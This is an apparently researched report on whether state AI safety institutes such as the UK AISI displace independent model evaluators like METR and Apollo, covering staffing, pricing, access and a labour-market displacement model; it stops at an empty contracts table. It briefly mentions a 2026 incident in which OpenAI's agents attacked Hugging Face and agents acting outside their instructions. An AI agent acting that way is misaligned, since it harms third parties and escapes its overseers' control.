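# Do government AI safety institutes crowd out independent evaluators of frontier models?

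## Who tests frontier models, and what crowding out would mean

Frontier models are the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. Each new one could help someone build a biological weapon or break into a power company's network, so specialists test the models for such abilities, often before the public can use them (pre-deployment testing). At first, the developers' own staff and a few small outside groups did nearly all of this testing. Governments joined them in 2023. Britain opened an AI Safety Institute that November and renamed it the AI Security Institute (AISI) in February 2025. The United States followed with its own institute, which it renamed the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) in June 2025.

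These state institutes test for free and recruit from the small number of people who know how to do the work. Nonprofits and companies that do the same work might lose work and staff as a result. They might also gain if the state pays them, shares its methods with them or gets developers used to outside testing. This report uses two terms from economics for these effects. Crowding out is a fall in independent evaluation because the state does or buys the same work, and crowding in is a rise in independent evaluation caused by the state's activity.

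### Testers and tests

Developers test their own models, which they know best. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (2025) reports that some developers claim this knowledge lets them get better performance from a model than outsiders can. But a company testing its own product also has a reason to be lenient. Government institutes answer to ministers instead of shareholders, and they can use secret information about threats. Independent evaluators are nonprofits or companies that neither develop frontier models nor belong to a government. The best known are METR, a nonprofit in Berkeley that measures what models can do on their own, and Apollo Research in London, which looks for deceptive behaviour. *International Agreements on AI Safety* also lists Faculty, Gray Swan AI, Haize Labs and VirtueAI.

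Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) estimate in *Frontier AI Auditing* that the specialised nonprofits and state institutes together probably have only a few hundred full-time staff. They give approximate figures of 21 to 50 at METR, 15 to 20 at Apollo and more than 100 technical staff at AISI.

*Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems*, the AI Security Institute's 2024 account of its first year, describes four testing techniques. Automated tests put long sets of questions to a model, and a second model grades the answers against experts' marking schemes. Agent tests give the model tools and a task of many steps, such as finding a string of text that the testers have hidden in a target computer. In expert red-teaming, specialists try to get harmful help out of the model. Human uplift studies compare people who have the model's help with people who have only a tool such as internet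 search. All four also involve elicitation, which means getting the model to show its full ability by rewriting prompts, training it further on similar tasks, getting round its safeguards, or building software that lets it use files or the web.

AISI sorts testing into tiers. Automated tests take a few days, or one to two weeks with checking and reporting. Manual work on a worrying result takes another one to two weeks, and full red-teaming or an uplift study can take several weeks. AISI presented these tiers as an ideal, and developers often allow less time. According to Brundage and colleagues, outside testers seldom get more than a few weeks, and often get only days.

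Almost all outside testing happens with the developer's consent. The closest thing to a legal duty is the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, whose signatories agree to independent external evaluations if they can find qualified assessors. Signing is voluntary, though a company that signs and follows the code is presumed to comply with the EU's AI Act. The US government has worked through agreements, most recently with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI, according to Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026).

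Brundage and colleagues give commercial reasons for developers to accept outside testing. Testers may find a fault before it becomes an expensive incident. Their approval reassures business customers and public agencies that cannot examine a model themselves, and it can help with insurers. If something goes wrong later, the company can also use it to show a court that it took reasonable care. AISI adds that a developer can repair its safeguards once testers have shown how to break them. For example, Marta Granados Hernández, writing in 2026 for the CEPA journal *Bandwidth*, reports that before OpenAI released GPT-5, AISI found more than a dozen weaknesses that could have let users develop biological weapons, and OpenAI fixed them all. These benefits depend on who the tester is, since a state institute can bring knowledge of weapons that no nonprofit has, and a private evaluator may bring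 a method that no state institute has yet tried.

The need for consent also gives the developer power over the tester. Lawrence Chan, formerly of METR, told Axios that because access is voluntary, "you have to stay on their good side" (*The people testing AI for danger can't keep up*, 2026). The developer is both the evaluator's customer and the party that controls its access to models, and a state institute on good terms with developers can affect the evaluator through either role.

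### Three channels

Hiring is the most obvious way government institutes could crowd out independent evaluators. Few people can build a hard agent test for a frontier model, and The Next Web has described the industry as one where evaluators and evaluated "come from the same talent pool." An engineer who joins AISI is unavailable to METR, Apollo or a developer that year. Higher pay does not appear to be what draws these people to government. *Regulating AI Agents* (2026) gives base pay for senior technical roles as $126,000 to $175,000 at AISI and $52,000 to $109,000 at the EU's AI Office, and reports that private evaluation organisations pay more still. If recruits come for public service or a closer look at unreleased models, an evaluator cannot keep them just by matching government salaries. Institutes can also add to the pool that evaluators later hire from, by training software engineers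 and security specialists to test models.

The second channel is developer demand. A company that can get a free test from a government may see no point in paying for a private one. How much this matters depends on how evaluators are funded, and few rely on selling tests alone. Brundage and colleagues describe a mixture of philanthropy and payments from AI companies, and Tech Policy Press' *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General Purpose AI* says that demand for independent assessment is growing without a suitable mechanism to fund it. A state institute cannot undercut a nonprofit that already charges nothing, but it could still crowd it out by persuading its donors that their money is no longer needed. The state can also support evaluators by buying their tests, giving them free software, or requiring developers to use them.

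Model access is the third, and it does not involve money. Access is rival when one tester's use of it leaves less for others. Access to an open-weight model is not rival, because anyone can download the model. Access to an unreleased model through a developer's interface usually is, because the developer sets aside limited computing, staff to answer questions and time before launch. Axios found testers who share a single rate-limited connection with other testers and quickly reach its limit. The article does not identify the other testers, so it shows that access can be rival but not that state institutes are using it up. A government could also ask developers for more access on behalf of all testers instead of competing for it.

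Counting evaluators would miss some of what can go wrong in these channels. *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues, 2026) calls an evaluation independent when the evaluators use their own judgement about methods and findings, and publish without undue influence from the developer or whoever supplies the infrastructure. The evaluators must also be able to run and repeat the tests, and have the means to continue their work. The paper's example is Kenya's state institute, which in 2025 wrote tasks and translated data for an international exercise led by Singapore and Britain, but there is no record of it running a model. An evaluator that became a supplier of questions for a government laboratory could double its staff and still become less independent in this sense.

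### Growth proves little

Independent evaluators have grown since 2023, but that doesn't show whether state institutes crowd them out. The answer depends on what would have happened to evaluators if the institutes had never opened, which nobody can observe.

Suppose independent evaluators employed 50 people in 2023 and 80 in 2026. If they would have employed 100 by then without government institutes, the institutes crowded out 20 jobs; if they would have employed only 60, the institutes crowded in 20. Observed employment is the same in both cases, so it can't show which happened. Rapid progress in the models led governments to open institutes, and it also led donors and developers to fund private testing, so public and private testing would have grown together even if neither affected the other.

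Research subsidies have the same problem. Wallsten warns in *The R&D Boondoggle* that officials may fund projects that firms would have undertaken anyway, in which case the subsidy adds nothing, even if the projects succeed. He proposes rewarding officials who avoid such projects, but this is hard to do because nobody can observe what firms would have done without the grant.

Even without an experiment, it helps to know where an institute's recruits worked before and where they would otherwise have gone, or whether a developer dropped a private test after a free one became available. Researchers can also compare countries that built large institutes with countries that built small ones, allowing for their other differences. Other industries where public and private testers have coexisted for decades are informative too, though none changes as quickly as AI.

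### How many people the state displaces

For the staff channel, a textbook model of the labour market can estimate how many fewer people other employers have because of state hiring. Suppose a field has L people, all working for employers other than the state, and the state then hires G people into it. The effect on other employers depends on two elasticities. The elasticity of labour supply, s, is the percentage by which the number of people willing to work in the field rises when pay rises by one per cent. The elasticity of other employers' demand, d, is the percentage by which they cut their staff when pay rises by one per cent.

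Let pay rise by a proportion w. Newcomers then add L × s × w people to the field, and other employers release L × d × w. Between them these must fill the state's G posts:

L × s × w + L × d × w = G

Solving for the rise in pay gives

w = (G/L) / (s + d)

and other employers' loss, L × d × w, comes to

G × d / (s + d)

The displacement share, d/(s + d), is the fraction of the state's hires offset by a fall in the number of people working for others. If nobody new can enter the field (s = 0), the share is one, and each state hire leaves other employers with one fewer person. If even a tiny rise in pay draws in many newcomers, the share approaches zero.

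Suppose a state institute hires 60 people in a field of 300, roughly the size that Brundage and colleagues suggest. Suppose also that d is 1, as one would expect for a nonprofit with a fixed payroll, which can afford about a tenth fewer people when salaries rise by a tenth. If the field is slow to train newcomers and s is 0.5, pay rises by about 13 per cent, 20 people enter the field and other employers lose 40. If the field trains newcomers faster and s is 2, pay rises by about 7 per cent, 40 people enter and other employers lose 20.

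The figures are illustrative and rest on somewhat doubtful assumptions. The model has one kind of worker and one wage, and the state hires its 60 people whatever the wage. The formula is exact only for small changes, but this hardly matters here, since an exact calculation with constant elasticities gives losses of about 39 and 19. The count of a few hundred includes the state's own staff and leaves out the developers' safety teams, so the true L could be well above or below 300.

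L affects who loses people, but not how many are displaced. Suppose L is 300, independent evaluators employ 60 of those people, and losses fall evenly. When s is 0.5, 40 people are displaced and the evaluators lose 8 of them. But if the field is really 3,000 people, because good machine-learning engineers can move between testing models and building them, the evaluators lose fewer than one. Much of the disagreement about staff comes from different assumptions about the size of the field. People who think of model testers as a small, separate profession will expect government hiring to hurt evaluators, while people who think of them as part of the software industry will expect a negligible effect. Losses may also fall unevenly. If a researcher who would never work for an AI company chooses AISI over METR, the loss falls only on METR.

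The model also leaves out crowding in, which can be added by supposing that the state's activity, for instance its contracts, leads other employers to want A more people at the old rate of pay. Their staff then changes by (s × A − d × G)/(s + d), so their staff numbers stay the same when A equals G × d/s. For the 60 hires above, that means 30 extra posts if s is 2 and 120 if s is 0.5. Where newcomers are slow to arrive, contracts alone are a poor remedy, since most of the extra money goes into raising pay for the same people. Training works better, because each person the state brings into the field who would not otherwise have come offsets one of its own hires.

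### When a free test replaces a paid one

To illustrate the effect on demand, suppose a developer values an outside test of its new model's hacking ability at $500,000, counting the faults it might find and the customers it might reassure. A private evaluator charges $300,000, and hosting any tester costs the developer another $50,000 in staff time. Without a state institute, the developer buys the private test, which costs $350,000 in total and leaves it $150,000 better off.

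Now suppose a state institute offers to test hacking ability for free. The developer pays only the hosting cost and is $450,000 better off. A second opinion on the same risk from the private evaluator might be worth $100,000 to the developer, but it still costs $350,000, so the developer cancels the private test. The two tests are substitutes, and the private evaluator has lost a customer to a free competitor.

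If a state institute tests whether a model helps with chemical weapons and a private evaluator tests whether it deceives its users, the developer uses both tests. A clean result on weapons gives no information about deception, so the state's test doesn't reduce the value of the private one.

| | Value of the private test to the developer | Full cost of the private test | What the developer does |
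|---|---|---|---|
| No state test | $500,000 | $350,000 | Buys the private test |
| Free state test of the same risk | $100,000 | $350,000 | Takes only the state test |
| Free state test of a different risk | $500,000 | $350,000 | Takes both |

A government institute can also crowd in private testing by making it cheaper. Suppose a private test costs a developer $350,000, including a $300,000 fee, but is worth only $320,000 to it, so the developer doesn't buy the test. If the state then publishes testing software that saves the evaluator work, and the fee drops to $200,000, the full cost falls to $250,000 and the developer buys it. AISI's Inspect, a framework for writing and running tests that anyone may use, is software of this kind, but that doesn't show that it has led any developer to buy a test.

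A government institute can crowd out an independent evaluator even when the two test for different risks, if the developer can't host both. A developer with two weeks before launch and enough staff to host only one tester will choose the one that leaves it better off, and a free test saves it $300,000. Crowding out therefore depends partly on whether the testers cover the same risks and partly on whether the developer has the time and staff to host both.

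### Public research and private research

Economists have argued for decades over whether public spending on research displaces private research. One well-known paper, Goolsbee's *Does Government R&D Policy Mainly Benefit Scientists and Engineers?* (1998), focuses on the effect on scientists' pay. Most research spending goes on salaries, and the number of scientists responds little to pay, so a good part of any increase in public money ends up as higher wages for existing scientists. Using American survey data on wages, Goolsbee found that federal research spending raised scientific pay significantly, most of all for physicists and aeronautical engineers, whose work was close to defence. *Rerouting the Pork Barrel*, a journalistic account of the result, reports no such rise for mining, civil, industrial and chemical engineers, who had little to do with defence. Goolsbee concluded that the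 usual estimates of what research policy achieves may be 30 to 50 per cent too high, and that higher wages crowd out invention even at firms that receive no public money.

That last step applies to model evaluators too. A government can harm METR or Apollo without taking any of their customers, by making their staff more expensive. But Goolsbee's scientists had trained for years in fields that outsiders could not easily enter, while a good security engineer can learn to test AI models much faster than a lawyer can become a physicist. Over a year or two, s may be as low for model testers as it was for his physicists, but it is unlikely to stay that low over five years.

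In *Should the Government Subsidize Supply or Demand in the Market for Scientists* (2000), Paul Romer argued that American policymakers had subsidised firms' demand for scientists without asking whether universities would train more of them. He thought the way higher education works held back the increase in supply.

Other evidence is more favourable to public spending. *Is Public R&D a Complement or Substitute for Private R&D?* (David, Hall and Toole, 2000) reviewed the econometric studies up to then and found mixed results. To estimate what would have happened without changes in funding, Fieldhouse and Mertens (2023), in *The Returns to Government R&D*, classified every significant post-war change in the research budgets of five large American agencies by its cause. They found that more non-defence funding led to more innovative activity and, in the long run, higher business productivity.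 This is good evidence that public research has economic benefits, but weaker evidence on crowding out, since productivity can rise while particular private laboratories shrink.

Two think tanks relay more direct claims made by others. AEI's *Federal R&D Funding Is Even More Valuable Than Washington Thinks* cites a literature review that found federal research complements private investment, in part because it pays to train graduate students, which provides the supply response Romer found lacking. ITIF's *Five Free Market Myths About Increasing Federal Research Funding* (2021) quotes an estimate that a public dollar given to firms produces $1.70 of research on average, 70 cents more than the government put in. For research in universities and government laboratories, it puts the extra at only 10 to 30 cents. ITIF campaigns for larger research budgets, so it has an interest in these numbers,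 but the gap between them is still relevant here. A state institute that tests models with its own staff resembles a government laboratory, while one that pays outside evaluators resembles a grant to firms. If the analogy holds, paying evaluators should draw in several times as much private effort for the same money.

It is uncertain how far the analogy with public research holds. Firms do research to sell the results, and public discoveries give them more to sell. But an evaluator sells a judgement, and if the state judges the same model for free, there may be no demand left for the evaluator's work. The spillovers that offset crowding out in these studies correspond, in testing, to shared methods, trained people and developers who are used to giving outsiders access.

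### The worry in print, and its opposite

Few people have explicitly raised the worry that government institutes crowd out independent AI evaluators. *Who Should Develop Which AI Evaluations?*, a memo by Thurnherr, Trager and colleagues, including staff of both Apollo Research and AISI, comes closest. They compare four ways of developing tests and say one drawback of leaving the work to state institutes is that it "does not encourage the emerging ecosystem of evaluation developers." This is a weaker claim than crowding out, since an institute could fail to encourage evaluators without harming them. The co-authors worry more that if governments do the work in-house and budgets then fall, nobody outside will be ready to take over. They want states to fund independent work through grants, accredit evaluators, and negotiate model access for them.

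In *Public vs Private Bodies*, Stein, Gandhi and colleagues (2024) compared nine auditing regimes, including aviation, nuclear cyber security and company accounts, and found governments most involved where harm to outsiders could be severe and the information was sensitive. For AI, they therefore propose that public bodies carry out the most safety-critical tests, especially those that require access to the model's internals, and that a private market under public supervision handle tests from the outside and audits of security and management. In principle, this keeps public bodies and private evaluators from competing for customers. It does little to reduce competition for staff, because Stein and colleagues also think that a jurisdiction as large as the EU or the US may need hundreds of public employees for auditing. In the arithmetic above, that would make G as large as the whole field.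 They advise state institutes to "build the ecosystem" with shared tools and training programmes, which would act on s.

Brundage and colleagues want private organizations to do most of the testing and governments to set the rules. They doubt that governments can hire and keep enough experts, and they do not want oversight of AI concentrated in one institution. Several of them work for METR, Apollo and other evaluators, which would gain from such an arrangement. Their case does not depend on AISI or CAISI having taken anything from private testers, and they cite both institutes' pre-deployment tests as examples of valuable public work. *U.S. to Evaluate Upcoming Models*, a May 2026 item in the DeepLearning.AI newsletter, argues more bluntly for private testing. It holds that standard tests should come out of the free market, and it objects to compulsory government tests on the grounds that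 they would slow American developers down.

AISI presents its work as adding to that of other evaluators. In *Early lessons* it writes that the science becomes richer as more parties attempt rigorous evaluation, and that it picks areas where its work will not duplicate efforts elsewhere. This implies that a developer would take both AISI's tests and an independent evaluator's. An institute has every reason to describe itself that way, and avoiding duplicate tests does not stop it competing for staff. Granados Hernández, writing from outside AISI in the CEPA article, takes a similar view. She explains the existence of METR and Apollo by the variety of risks, which no single tester has the expertise to cover. She also writes that AISI "poached top talent" from DeepMind and other leading laboratories. If most of its recruits came from there, much of the displacement fell on developers, and the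 public gained testers who had worked for them.

Some proposals would have the state create demand for private oversight. Hadfield and Clark's *Regulatory Markets* proposes that governments require AI companies to buy oversight from private regulators that the government licenses. Clark co-founded Anthropic, one of the companies that would have to buy it. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025) favours a cheaper form of help, legal safe harbours for third-party evaluators. Private testing can also substitute for government testing. Scale AI's *First Independent Model Evaluator for the USAISI*, which announces the company's own agreement with the American institute, presents private testing as a way to spare governments the cost and delay of building their own laboratories.

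Nobody appears to have measured any of this. The published arguments contain no estimate of s or d for people who test AI models, no count of private tests that developers dropped when free ones became available, and no comparison of evaluators' growth with what it would have been without government involvement.

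## The UK AI Security Institute as an employer

Hiring is the easiest of the three channels to examine, because AISI publishes its pay scales and announces its senior recruits. In the AI Security Institute's *Fourth progress report* (2024), the technology investor Ian Hogarth recalls that when he arrived in June 2023 to lead the government task force that became AISI, the ministry responsible for it employed one AI researcher, a policy adviser called Nitarshan Rajkumar. In November 2023 Rishi Sunak, then prime minister, made the task force permanent and promised to fund its work for the rest of the decade, according to the UK government's *Prime Minister launches new AI Safety Institute*.

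### From one researcher to more than a hundred

The AI Security Institute (AISI) hired 23 researchers between October 2023 and February 2024. By its own count, it had more than 30 technical staff by May 2024 and more than 100 by 2026. The New York Times' *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026) puts the whole workforce at roughly 100, but that number probably covers only technical staff, since AISI also employs people in policy, strategy and operations.

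The AI Security Institute (AISI) says its budget is £66 million per financial year. The New York Times puts total government backing at £360 million, which would last about five and a half years at that rate. AFP reports in *Britain pledges more funding to guard against AI risks* that the government's October 2026 Budget package gives AISI an additional £120 million, but does not say over how many years. Spread over three years, it would raise the annual budget by about 60 per cent.

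Technical salaries probably take up a small part of AISI's £66 million budget. If 100 technical staff cost an average of £128,000 each, including pensions but not payroll taxes, the total would be £12.8 million, or about a fifth of the budget. The rest has to cover computing, other staff, and contracts and grants to outsiders. AISI could afford many more testers, so its hiring is more likely to be limited by its pay ceiling and the number of suitable people than by its budget.

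The UK government is also funding security work outside AISI. Professional Security's *Budget comments* (2026) lists £40 million for a National Agentic Security Unit, which will investigate incidents in which AI agents act outside their instructions, and £165 million for a biosecurity initiative. METR did similar work to the new unit's when it investigated the July 2026 attack by OpenAI's agents on Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models. If the unit investigates with its own staff, it will want people with the same skills as METR's.

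### Pay and hiring rules

AISI can pay far more than an ordinary government department because it is exempt from the civil service's pay framework for digital and data specialists. It adds a "technical allowance" to a normal civil service salary. The allowance is paid monthly with the salary, but AISI's 28.97 per cent pension contribution applies only to the base salary. The table compares the pay scales in a job advert that was online by February 2025 with those in the AI Security Institute's *Expression of Interest*, an advert from August 2026. The pension column shows the 2026 rate applied to the 2026 base salary.

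| Level | Total pay, both adverts | Base pay, February 2025 | Base pay, August 2026 | Employer's pension contribution, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | £65,000–£75,000 | £35,720 | £39,850 | £11,500 |
| 4 | £85,000–£95,000 | £42,495 | £47,355 | £13,700 |
| 5 | £105,000–£115,000 | £55,805 | £61,620 | £17,900 |
| 6 | £125,000–£135,000 | £68,770 | £74,605 | £21,600 |
| 7 | £145,000 | £68,770 | £74,605 | £21,600 |

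Without the allowance, AISI's best-paid researchers would earn about half as much. Total cash pay did not change at any level between February 2025 and August 2026, because the government raised the base and cut the allowance by the same amount. After inflation, a recruit who started in August 2026 earned less than one who had started at the same level in February 2025.

AISI pays well by the standards of British public research. In August 2026, The Alan Turing Institute (2026), the national centre for data science and AI, advertised a fixed-term job in its defence and national security directorate at £45,505 to £51,241. AISI's lowest technical level pays at least £13,000 more, though the two may not require the same experience.

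*Regulating AI Agents* reported that private evaluators pay more than AISI, but this may not have been true of Apollo in 2024, when it could not meet some candidates' salary expectations. AI companies pay far more than either. According to The New York Times, many of AISI's staff turned down packages worth millions of dollars to do what some of them call a "tour of duty" in government. AISI staff other than senior leaders can earn at most £145,000, or about $195,000.

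On pay alone, AISI should find it easiest to recruit from universities, harder from evaluators, and very hard from AI companies. But it can also offer public service, early access to models, and job security, since it has government funding for years ahead.

The AI Security Institute (AISI) can hire people of almost any nationality for technical jobs and sponsor their visas, but its other staff must meet the civil service's nationality rules. Some jobs also require national security vetting. The two lower levels usually require at least two years' recent residence in Britain, and the highest usually requires ten. A researcher who moves from California to London may therefore have to wait two years to do the more sensitive work, while one who already lives in London can start much sooner. This makes Apollo, which is based in London, more exposed to AISI's hiring than METR, which is based in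 California.

In May 2024 AISI announced that it would open an office in San Francisco, across the bay from METR's base in Berkeley, partly to hire more people. In November 2026 its careers page listed jobs in London and six other British cities but did not mention San Francisco. Because AISI recruits mainly in Britain, it competes less for METR's staff than it would with an office nearby.

### Where recruits came from and where leavers went

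Public announcements and staff pages identify the previous workplace of ten AISI recruits. Three came from AI companies. Jade Leung, who led OpenAI's governance team, joined in October 2023 and became AISI's chief technology officer. Geoffrey Irving writes in *Why I joined AISI* that he left Google DeepMind to become a research director and had also led a team at OpenAI. Pawan Mudigonda, another research director, also came from DeepMind.

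Two research directors, Chris Summerfield and Yarin Gal, were Oxford professors. Adam Beaumont came from the intelligence agency GCHQ to serve as interim director, according to Transformer's *UK AISI hires ex-GCHQ AI chief as interim director*. His successor, Henry de Zoete, had been the prime minister's AI adviser. Hogarth came from investing. Xander Davies, who leads a team that tries to break models' safeguards, studied at Harvard and chose AISI over a technology job in San Francisco.

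Only the tenth recruit came from an organisation that tests AI systems independently. In October 2023 the task force announced that it had recruited a leader from Humane Intelligence, an American nonprofit that organises public tests of AI. If this person kept the old job part-time, the nonprofit lost less than a full member of staff.

Fewer of the people who left AISI can be traced. Geoffrey Irving writes in *Reflections on AISI* (2026) that he is returning to California for family reasons and will start a nonprofit for alignment research, which aims to make AI systems do what people intend. Antony Declercq, AISI's head of institutional strategy, went to RAND Europe, a policy research institute, according to RAND. Rajkumar left the civil service in August 2024, according to UKTN's *AI Safety Institute co-creator leaves civil service* (2024). Gal and Oliver Ilott, Beaumont's predecessor,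 have also given up their AISI posts.

Two other moves came to light in October 2026, when OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang. Associated Press' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026) does not give their earlier employers. But Korbak and Balesni jointly led a July 2025 paper on monitoring the written reasoning of AI models, which lists Korbak's affiliation as AISI and Balesni's as Apollo Research. Either could have had another job between the paper and OpenAI, so the table marks their moves as probable.

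| Direction of move | People |
|---|---|
| Independent evaluator to AISI | One leader from Humane Intelligence |
| AISI to independent evaluator | None traced; Irving and Declercq went to nonprofit research |
| AI company to AISI | Leung, Irving, Mudigonda |
| AISI to AI company | Korbak (probable) |
| Independent evaluator to AI company | Balesni (probable) |

This count is very incomplete. It covers about a tenth of AISI's present technical staff, and even that is an overstatement, since several of the ten are managers or have left. Institutes announce the appointment of directors but not engineers, so the count could easily miss an engineer who left Apollo for AISI. AISI says its technical staff include people from nonprofit laboratories, but does not name them or say how many there are. Even if the ten were a random sample, one recruit in ten from an evaluator would be consistent with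 a true share anywhere from under 1 per cent to about 45 per cent.

A recruit's previous employer is also only a rough guide to what they would have done without AISI. Davies came from a university, but a technology company lost him as a recruit. Someone who left DeepMind because they were tired of working for a developer might have gone to METR if AISI had not existed, in which case METR lost a recruit without losing any current staff. Exit interviews or a survey of AISI's staff could give a rough answer, but nobody appears to have published either.

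### Whom Apollo lost people to

In a review of its first year, Apollo Research (2024) wrote that limited funding had made it harder to hire and keep talented people, "some of whom took up industry roles instead." It said it could not make offers quickly enough or with enough certainty, and could not match the salaries that candidates expected. Its leaders also spent much more time raising money than they had planned.

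AI companies were evidently a stronger rival to Apollo than AISI was. They are the only competitors Apollo mentions, and they could beat it on all three counts. Money caused Apollo's difficulty, which it would have had even if AISI had never opened.

AISI may still have drawn some people away from Apollo. Apollo wrote that only some of the people it lost went to industry, and it had a contract with AISI at the time, which gave it a reason not to criticise it. Both were hiring in the same city in the same months, when Apollo grew from 7 to 15 full-time staff and AISI took on more than 20 researchers. AISI's funding was also more secure. Apollo aimed to keep at least six months' spending in reserve, while a prime minister had promised AISI money until 2030. A candidate with a family and a mortgage might well have preferred AISI for that reason, even at the same salary.

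But Apollo more than doubled its staff in about eight months, and its new employees could usually contribute to its main projects within one or two weeks. An organisation that finds eight suitable people that fast on an uncertain budget is limited more by money than by a lack of candidates. The best remedy for such an evaluator is a larger or steadier income, which a state institute can provide as a customer.

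### The displacement formula with real headcounts

Real headcounts can now replace the illustrative figures in the displacement formula, d/(s + d). AISI has hired about 100 technical staff (G), almost all since 2023. Brundage and colleagues estimate that METR and Apollo together employ between 36 and 70 people, so 50 is a reasonable round figure. The elasticity of other employers' demand, d, remains 1.

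L, the number of people in the field outside government, is much less certain. Counting only specialised model testers, it might be 200 (a field of 300 less AISI's 100). Including the machine-learning and security engineers who could move into testing, 3,000 is a cautious figure. The table assumes that losses fall evenly on all employers in the field. It uses the exact constant-elasticity calculation instead of the simple formula because 100 hires are a large shock to a field of 200.

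| Size of the field, L | Elasticity of supply, s | Jobs lost by all other employers | Jobs lost by METR and Apollo |
|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | 0.5 | 61 | 15 |
| 200 | 2 | 28 | 7 |
| 3,000 | 0.5 | 66 | 1 |
| 3,000 | 2 | 33 | fewer than 1 |

AISI would therefore have reduced the staff of METR and Apollo by between less than one person and about 15. Losing 15 would be serious for organisations with 50 staff between them. Quadrupling s roughly halves the loss, but increasing L, the size of the field, from 200 to 3,000 cuts it to about a fourteenth. The estimate depends mainly on L, and so on which jobs AISI's recruits would otherwise have taken.

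The available evidence suggests that AISI's staff chose from a wide field of employers. Davies's alternative was a technology company, Irving and Mudigonda came from DeepMind, and the staff who told The New York Times about their offers had received them from AI companies. But the largest companies wanted all of these people. Junior researchers with fewer offers may have had a narrow field, choosing between AISI, Apollo and a university. Evaluators could also lose more than 15 people in total if losses fall unevenly. A loss of a few people seems most likely, though the evidence is thin.

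The new money could increase the loss. If AISI used it to double its technical staff to 200 while the rest of the field stayed the same, METR and Apollo's combined loss in the narrow field would rise to about 27 people with s at 0.5, and to 12 with s at 2. In the wide field it would still be only one or two. These figures are a warning about rapid expansion rather than a forecast, since the rest of the field will also change and AISI's careers page listed no open technical jobs in November 2026.

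### People the institute brings into the field

Some of AISI's recruits were new to the field, but the calculation counts them all as people already in it. If half were newcomers whom no other testing organisation would have attracted, AISI would have taken only 50 people from the field, and the loss to METR and Apollo in the narrow case would fall from 15 to about 8, or from 7 to about 4.

There is some evidence that AISI has brought new people into model testing. Summerfield runs an Oxford laboratory that studies how people process information, and Gal was also an academic. The New York Times describes a staff drawn from intelligence agencies, universities and technology companies. Few of them are likely to have tested frontier models before 2023, because hardly anyone did then. AISI pays more than other public research jobs, which gives university researchers a financial reason to move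 into testing. Apollo was less able to offer that incentive because its funding was uncertain.

AISI also trains its staff, who get five days a year for learning, an annual learning stipend, and money for conferences. In *Reflections on AISI*, Irving recommends the institute to people early in their careers because they can do advanced technical work there under experienced research leaders, but he was trying to recruit for it at the time. Independent evaluators train people too. Apollo mentored researchers in MATS, a programme for people entering AI safety, and published a beginner's guide to model evaluation.

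The value of s depends partly on how quickly newcomers can learn the work. Apollo's figure of one or two weeks suggests that a strong machine-learning researcher can become useful quickly. But Apollo chose those people from a larger pool of applicants, so its experience is weak evidence of how many others could do the job. Adding a junior engineer to an existing team is also easier than finding someone to lead one. Irving ends his essay by asking experienced research directors to take his job, which suggests that the shortage is worst at the top.

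Training only helps evaluators if some of the trained people go on to work for them. The "tour of duty" makes this more likely, because people who see government as a temporary post will leave. If AISI's 100 technical staff stay for two years on average, roughly as long as Irving did, about 50 would leave each year. If one in ten of these joined an independent evaluator, METR, Apollo and their peers would gain five experienced testers a year, enough to replace 15 lost staff in three years. Evaluators would gain almost no one if nearly all the leavers went to AI companies.

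The few known departures from AISI are mixed evidence on crowding out. Irving's is the most encouraging for independent work, although his new nonprofit will do research rather than testing. When he left DeepMind, he believed that most of the safety research he cared about fitted better inside a developer. After two years at AISI he called this "a bad take", and he now argues that AI companies pursue a fairly narrow set of safety strategies and that independent organisations may be needed to find others. He might have moved to a nonprofit without working at AISI, but he says he changed his mind after leaving DeepMind.

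Korbak probably went from AISI to OpenAI, where he became the company's main technical contact for METR during its investigation of the Hugging Face attack. A former state tester inside a developer can make an outside evaluator's work easier because he knows what the evaluator needs to see, but he also has to keep the company's trust. Korbak said OpenAI told him it had dismissed him because of how he communicated with METR, according to the Indian Express' *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026). OpenAI says that he and two dismissed colleagues broke its rules on sensitive information and that the dismissals were unrelated to raising safety concerns.

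## The UK AI Security Institute as a customer and funder

Since 2023, AISI has paid outsiders, as well as its own staff, to write tests, attack models' safeguards and study risks. This funding could partly offset the loss of staff AISI hires from independent evaluators. How much it does depends on what AISI buys, from whom and on what terms.

### Making a test or buying one

Thurnherr and colleagues distinguish four ways a state institute can get a new test: build it with its own staff, build it jointly with hired experts, pay an outside group to build it alone, or leave the job to an AI company. Building in-house protects secrets and keeps the institute independent of the companies, but it is expensive. Joint work brings in outside expertise but takes time to coordinate. An outside group working alone can try riskier ideas, and several such groups can check one another's results, but the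 institute learns less about how they made their tests. AI companies have plenty of expertise but an obvious interest in flattering results.

Another reason for AISI to buy is that its pay ceiling doesn't apply to a contractor's staff, so it can contract for the work of people it could not afford to employ.

Buying from evaluators doesn't relieve the shortage of testers, though, because a post that AISI pays an evaluator to fill adds as much to demand as a post inside AISI. Independent evaluators may lose staff if AISI hires ten testers itself, but if it pays one evaluator to hire them, that evaluator grows and the loss falls on everyone else in the field, including evaluators that did not win the contract.

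An institute cannot buy everything, either, because it needs staff who can judge whether a purchased test works. This is why Thurnherr and colleagues want governments to consider how easily they can verify a test before leaving its development to others. A government with no testers of its own would be a poor customer for METR or Apollo, since it could not tell their work from a consultancy's imitation of it. AISI therefore needs some of its hires in order to buy tests well.

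### What AISI has bought

The British government announces its contracts on two websites, Contracts Finder (2024) and Find a Tender. The earliest contract in the table below dates from September 2023, when AISI was still a small task force. Under this contract, Trail of Bits, a security company, was paid to develop tests of AI models' hacking ability, according to Find a Tender's *Impact Assessment of Global Proliferation of AI Cyber Capabilities on National Security* (2023). The ministry invited no other bids because, it said, only Trail of Bits could do the work. OpenMined, a nonprofit that builds software for sharing data privately, listed itself as one of the task force's eleven partners that year. The others included Apollo, Faculty, Trail of Bits and ARC Evals, which later became METR.

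Two commercial databases fill gaps in the official record. BidStats' *AISI Safeguard Surveys Partner* (2024) gives the value of a contract with Faculty, a British AI company, and Stotles' *CNI Monitoring* lists RAND Europe as the supplier for another contract. Contract values in the table include any extensions the ministry announced.

| Start | Supplier | Task | Value | Listed by |
|---|---|---|---|---|
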